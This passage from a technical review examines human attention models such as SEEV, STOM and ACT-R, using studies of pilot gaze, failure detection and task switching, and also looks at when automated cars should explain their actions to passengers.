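S-PRINT predicted how long people would take to detect and repair faults with and without the aid, under higher and lower workload. The correlation between predicted and observed times was .99 for detection and .88 for total repair. With four conditions, only the correlation for detection times is statistically significant.

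S-PRINT predicts how well an operator will respond to a failure based on how much work the automation does, how reliable it is, how salient the failure is, and whether the automation gives wrong advice or no advice. Like SEEV, it has no setting for trust.

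## What the models leave out, and the models that try to supply it

N-SEEV counts an event as noticed as soon as the simulated eye lands on it, but people can look straight at a problem and miss it. Mumaw and Billman cite Spanair flight 5022, which crashed after a visual check failed to reveal that the flaps were in the wrong position for take-off. SEEV also doesn't explain how operators learn what to expect from automation, or why they sometimes stick with an unimportant task. Researchers have built other models to fill these gaps, though most have been tested less than SEEV.

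### Whether looking in the right place helps

If dwell time is a good guide to awareness, pilots who catch a problem should look more at the display that shows it. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, compared pilots who caught problems with pilots who didn't. Nineteen first officers from a US airline served as the pilot monitoring in a Boeing 737 simulator, watching the instruments and moving levers on request while another pilot flew. The pilot flying was working with the researchers and made scripted mistakes.

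The first officers faced 15 problems over four flights, and the researchers analysed gaze during four of these problems. In two, an instruction from air traffic control made it hard to reach a point on the route at the required height and speed, and first officers succeeded if they pointed this out. In another, the flying pilot asked for a flap setting at about 190 knots, above its 170-knot limit, so the first officer should have waited to select it. In the last, the flying pilot failed to ask for flaps as the aircraft slowed.

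Successful pilots seemed to look more at whichever display mattered most. When the problem was mainly with height, they favoured the navigation display, which showed the aircraft's vertical path. For the two flap problems, they favoured the main flight display, which showed airspeed. Unsuccessful pilots divided their gaze between the two displays in much the same way each time.

Zaal and colleagues had made no predictions about this comparison and ran no significance tests on it. They had usable gaze data from only 17 pilots, and on some problems few pilots failed. Timing may also explain part of the difference. In the early-flaps problem, they measured gaze from the other pilot's request until the first officer moved the lever. First officers who obeyed at once had hardly any time to look anywhere, while those who waited would naturally have watched the airspeed fall. Looking at the airspeed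 could therefore have been a result of catching the problem as well as a cause.

Zaal and colleagues suggest that people who monitor well look for information about the problem they face instead of following a standard scan. SEEV can represent this if the modeller, who knows when a problem begins, raises a display's relevance at that moment, but a real pilot has to discover the problem first.

The study also tested a prediction about an automated cue, the flight director, which shows on the main flight display how to steer along the planned path. The airline's instructors expected it to keep pilots looking at that display during the final approach. Instead, pilots looked at the display for 41% of the approach with the flight director on and 49% with it off, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .056). Zaal and colleagues suggest that, without the guidance, pilots may have needed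 longer to work out what the aircraft was doing. Their area of interest covered the whole display, so the figures can't show whether the flight director made pilots look less at the raw data around its guidance.

### Knowledge that fades between looks

SEEV predicts where an operator will look. Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley's attention and situation awareness model adds a second stage that tracks situation awareness, the operator's understanding of what is happening and what will probably happen next. This awareness rises when the operator looks at relevant information and decays as the operator forgets or attends to other things.

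A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the second stage adds. Suppose awareness runs from 0 to 1, each look at a gauge closes half the gap to 1, and awareness decays between looks with a time constant of 20 seconds. One operator looks for half a second every 5 seconds, and another looks for 2 seconds every 20 seconds. Both have a percent dwell time of 10, but just before each look, the first operator's awareness has fallen to about 0.64 and the second's to about 0.23.

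SEEV's strong results in light aircraft support only the first stage, because they concern where pilots looked. Testing the second stage requires a separate measure of what operators know. The anaesthesia study included such a measure and found only a weak link between scanning and awareness, but it did not test this model's rules for gaining and losing knowledge.

A single awareness score also omits what the operator believes. In the Boeing 747 experiment, nine pilots looked at an unsuitable autopilot mode but did not change it. A model that assumes every relevant look improves awareness will overestimate how well such pilots understand the situation. To predict their mistake, a modeller would have to include what each pilot thought the mode label meant.

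### How operators revise what they expect

In SEEV, the modeller chooses the expectancy for each display and can change it between conditions. The equation has no rule for how an operator arrives at that expectancy or how much one failure should change it. This gap matters for automation because people seem to respond to their whole history with a system, as Bagheri and Jamieson's participants did, and because N-SEEV may have underpredicted the effect of a first failure.

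Different learning rules give very different estimates of the chance of an error. Suppose an operator has checked an alert panel against the gauge 100 times without finding an error, and then finds one. If the operator gives every check equal weight and starts with no strong opinion, the estimate rises from about 1% to 2%. If the operator instead moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards each new result, it jumps from almost zero to 20%, then falls back to about 2% after ten more checks without an error. SEEV could use either estimate, but they imply very different amounts of looking just after the error.

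Johnson (2015) replaced a fixed expectation with uncertainty that grows while the operator looks elsewhere. Twelve people in a lunar-landing simulator switched between an autopilot and two manual modes. When they took manual control of two axes, the percentage of their attention on the attitude indicator increased by 14%, and attention to the instruments for two less important tasks fell by 5%. When a switch left the flying task with the same controller, attention to the attitude indicator fell by up to 13%, because the required tilt changed more slowly later in the landing and needed fewer corrections.

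Johnson's simulated pilot keeps an estimate of each aspect of the vehicle's state, such as its tilt. The estimate becomes less certain between looks, which prompts the pilot to look at the instrument again. Each look corrects the estimate, which the pilot uses to control the vehicle. Senders's account of uncertainty is similar, but in Johnson's model the same estimates also determine how well the pilot flies.

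An invented example shows why gaze shifts after a change of control. Suppose a pilot looks again when the variance of the estimated tilt reaches 4 (a standard deviation of 2°). The pilot can wait 16 seconds between looks if the variance grows by 0.25 a second under the autopilot, but only one second if it grows by 4 a second under manual control.

The predicted and recorded shares of attention for each instrument differed by no more than 3.6% on average. Johnson compared the model's predictions of flying performance, workload and situation awareness with the data only qualitatively.

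This approach can represent trust naturally. A pilot who trusts the autopilot believes that the vehicle is following its plan, so uncertainty grows slowly and the pilot looks less. But Johnson's participants started the changes of control themselves, whereas an autopilot can fail silently. The pilot's uncertainty would then keep growing at the old, slow rate, because it depends on what the pilot believes. The model would need a rule for how the pilot comes to suspect a failure.

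In *Experiments and a model of pilot system failure detection*, Kaderka (2014) studied how pilots detect failures in lunar-landing simulators. Fourteen experienced aircraft pilots had to detect a thruster stuck on, a noisy flight director or a fuel leak. Their detection times depended on the type of failure and on how many axes they were controlling by hand. In a second experiment, Kaderka recorded the gaze of 12 pilots. After changing from autopilot to manual control, they looked more at the instruments needed for flying, but they did not detect failures on those instruments any faster.

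Just before reporting a failure, these pilots took longer looks at the part of the display that showed it. Kaderka concluded that pilots detect a failure in two steps, first noticing that a reading conflicts with what they expected and then watching the instrument to confirm it. He built a model with a threshold for each step. After he adjusted both thresholds, the model's detection times were within two seconds of the pilots' in most cases. The model can therefore reproduce these times, but he would need new data to show that it can predict others.

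*Supervisors’ Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy* (Bao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) offers another alternative to SEEV's fixed terms, this time for value. The model assigns each display an importance V between 0 and 1 and gives it the weight −ln(1 − V). It multiplies this weight by a second factor, which is largest when V is 0.5 and the importance is therefore most ambiguous. Two displays with importances of 0.9 and 0.5 would get 70% and 30% of looking, compared with 64% and 36% if looking were proportional to importance.

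Bao and colleagues tested this model with fourteen students, who watched the speeds of four fans in a simulated subway control system, and report good agreement with its predictions. But all four speeds changed every second, so the experiment could not show how well a model without a bandwidth term works when some displays change faster than others.

### Building the scan from goals

Byrne and Kirlik used ACT-R, a general theory of thinking and memory, to simulate how airline pilots scan their displays step by step. Their simulated pilot first picks a goal, such as flying or navigating, and works out what information the goal requires. It then chooses a display that shows that information, usually one close to where it is already looking.

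The researchers compared the simulation with three pilots flying approaches to Santa Barbara in a simulator resembling a Boeing 757. On some approaches the pilots had a synthetic vision display, a computer-drawn picture of the terrain for when fog or darkness hides it. The display also showed flight data, and the pilots used it as a second instrument panel even when they didn't need a view outside.

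One explanation, from ACT-R, is that a pilot who has just taken a reading from the synthetic display can find the next one there faster than by moving to another instrument. SEEV could represent this saving in time as low effort, but it does not specify which reading the pilot wants next.

Byrne and Kirlik adjusted two settings by trial and error until the simulation matched how the pilots divided their gaze in the second phase of the approach, with the synthetic display on. They kept those settings for everything else.

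| Phase of approach | Synthetic display | Variance explained in shares of looking | Variance explained in moves between displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Off | 85% | 79% |
| First | On | 68% | 42% |
| Second | Off | 93% | 77% |
| Second | On | 98% (used to set the model) | 69% |

Without the 98% figure, the average for shares of looking is 82%. Predicting moves between displays was harder, but the simulation usually explained more than two-thirds of the variance without further adjustment. These figures come from only one simulation run per condition, and the three pilots scanned differently from one another. Byrne and Kirlik suspect that an unusual run or pilot caused the 42% figure.

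Byrne and Kirlik did not compare ACT-R's predictions with SEEV's for the same approaches, so their results don't show that ACT-R is more accurate. ACT-R is also much more work to apply. The modeller needs a detailed analysis of the pilot's tasks, and Byrne and Kirlik had to connect their simulated pilot to a flight simulator running in real time. A designer who only wants to know how much pilots will look at a proposed display may be better off with SEEV.

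ACT-R might eventually help model learning, since it includes learning mechanisms. Byrne and Kirlik suggested testing these on the data from their four-gauge experiment, in which people gradually learned how well movement predicted alarms.

### Choosing between tasks

An L-1011 airliner crashed into the Everglades after its pilots became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude. SEEV gives altitude a high value, so it would have predicted frequent looks at the altimeter. Where the crew looked seems to have depended more on the task they chose than on the value of the displays.

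*Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) adapts SEEV to predict these choices. Its strategic task overload management model (STOM) applies when someone has too much to do and can work on only one task at a time. At each step, the simulated operator either continues the current task or switches to another. A waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, important or salient (if it makes a sound, for example). Unlike SEEV, STOM has a term for interest but none for expectancy.

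Wickens and colleagues based STOM on 31 earlier experiments. When people had a choice, they stayed with their current task about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 62%), even though participants in many of the experiments had been told to do two tasks equally often and switch between them at random. When people did switch, they chose the easier task about 63% of the time. For the other influences, the researchers had enough data to say whether each attracts or repels people but not how strongly.

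The 60% figure is hard to apply without knowing how often people choose whether to stay or switch. Wickens and colleagues suggest a step of about 0.7 seconds, the shortest time pilots spent on any task in one simulator study. If people had a 40% chance of switching at every step, they would spend an average of only 1.75 seconds on a task. The other influences would have to make people much more persistent to account for a crew that worked on the landing gear until the aircraft crashed.

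Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested STOM in the experiment behind the S-PRINT tool, reported in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*. The abstract reports 56 participants, but the methods section reports 54. Participants managed a simulated spacecraft's air supply on one screen and a robotic arm on two others. In half the design they steered the arm by hand, and in the other half an autopilot moved it while they controlled its speed and chose camera views. For safety, everyone had to stop the arm before giving the air system more than a glance.

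The decision aid for the air system worked in the first six trials. In the seventh, it indicated a fault but gave no advice. A head tracker recorded which way participants were facing. Because the screens spanned about 120 degrees, this was enough to show which task they were facing, but not whether they were reading the aid's advice or the raw data about the air supply.

Participants attended more to the air system when it had a fault and when the arm was on autopilot. Those in the autopilot group gave the air system 73% of their attention during the fault in the sixth trial and 83% in the seventh, when the aid failed. Wickens and colleagues report that STOM explained 96% of the variance across eight conditions.

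However, the researchers had changed the model to fit the results. Because participants spent longer on harder tasks, they made difficulty increase predicted attention instead of reducing it. With the original sign for difficulty, the model would have predicted less attention to the air system once the aid failed, because repairing the fault became harder while the ratings of interest and salience stayed the same. Their explanation is that people avoid starting a hard task but find it difficult to leave once they have begun. This is plausible and fits the Everglades crash, but they need to test it on new data.

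They also dropped priority, which had made some versions of the model fit worse. In an earlier test of STOM with four of the NASA laboratory tasks, priority had likewise hardly affected which task people chose. But the robotic-arm experiment was a poor test of priority, because the researchers told participants that both tasks were equally important. Its results give little reason to remove task importance from SEEV's value term.

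The 96% is less impressive for other reasons. The researchers had separate ratings of interest and salience for fault and fault-free periods from only 11 participants. They also had to estimate how much harder the last fault was, because nobody had rated it separately. The ratings produced only six different predictions for the eight conditions. The effects of a fault and of the autopilot added together, so almost any model that added two effects in the right directions would have fitted well.

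### Sound, peripheral vision and differences between people

SEEV deals only with vision, but STOM includes sound as a form of salience. Wickens and colleagues estimated from studies of how quickly people respond to interruptions that a sound is 12% more salient than a visual signal. But a loud alarm doesn't guarantee awareness. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents, including Tatarstan flight 363, in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down. In some of them, a warning system called out "terrain" for as long as ten seconds.

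Pilots can notice a fast-moving airspeed scale, or the other pilot's movements, in their peripheral vision, but N-SEEV counts only direct looks. Johnson's approach might handle this better, since a peripheral glimpse could reduce the uncertainty in an estimate without removing it. A modeller would need to measure how much people learn from such glimpses at different distances from where they are looking.

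SEEV also usually predicts the same scan for everyone. Mumaw and Billman cite a few studies suggesting that skilled pilots read an instrument with shorter fixations, so a low dwell time can be a sign of skill. Wickens and colleagues fitted STOM to individual participants and found an average correlation of .96, close to the figure for the whole group. But each person used the arm in only one mode, so each correlation uses at most four data points.

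Moving objects and text don't fit easily into areas of interest. An aircraft symbol drifts across a traffic display, so the modeller must either keep redrawing its area or treat the whole display as one area. A written message doesn't change while someone reads it, so its bandwidth is zero, but reading it may take ten seconds. Afterwards the reader has little reason to look again unless they forget the message. A model based on uncertainty could represent this by letting uncertainty fall as the person reads, but Johnson tested his model only on a set of flight instruments.

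### Deciding when a machine should explain itself

Several researchers in Germany want to use SEEV to decide when an automated car should explain what it is doing. *Efficiently Explained* (Bairy and Fränzle, 2024) gives the example of a car that stops at a green light to let an emergency vehicle pass. Explaining the stop too early or too late wastes the passenger's mental effort. If the explanation comes too early, the passenger may ignore or forget it, and if it comes too late, the passenger will already be looking around for the reason.

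The model is a game between the car and a passenger who acts partly at random, and it builds on a version that Bairy and Fränzle (2023) published a year earlier. Every second, the car either explains or waits. SEEV gives the probability that the passenger will start searching for a reason. Because there is only one area of interest, salience, effort and value stay constant and only expectancy grows. Each choice has a mental workload, and a computer works backwards from the event to find the choices with the lowest expected total.

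If the event is 5 to 15 seconds away, the best time to explain is three seconds before it. If it is 16 or more seconds away, two explanations are best in the model, one after two seconds and the other three seconds before the event. These times depend on the costs, which Bairy and Fränzle describe as "educated guesses".

In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 17 people who played a computer game in a university shop. A word on the screen named a colour, and players steered a figure to collect coins of that colour. They reacted in 2.58 seconds on average, which Bairy and colleagues regard as confirming the three-second prediction.

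The experiment only weakly confirms the model's prediction. The researchers did not vary how far in advance the instruction came, so they can't show that three seconds is better than two or five. The model predicted which timing would cause the least mental work, but the experiment measured how fast people acted on a one-word instruction. Some players probably needed more than three seconds even for that. The researchers also didn't record eye movements, so the experiment didn't test SEEV's part in the model.

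The game's objective would also need to change for someone who has to supervise the automation. Bairy and Fränzle penalize looking around and assign it no benefit, so an explanation succeeds if it saves the passenger from checking the road. This is reasonable for a passenger with no duties, but for a driver who must catch the car's mistakes, the same explanation could discourage a useful check of the raw data.

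*What to tell when?* (Rakow, Hajnorouzi and Bairy, 2023) makes a broader proposal that could allow for this. The system would choose what information to give as well as when to give it, putting the user's safety first and comfort second. A simulated user would switch between modes, so that a tired driver, for example, would accept less information at a time. Designers could then compare versions of a system by how often the simulated user reached these goals. Rakow and colleagues consider several psychological models for the simulated user, including SEEV, but they have not yet built or tested the full game.
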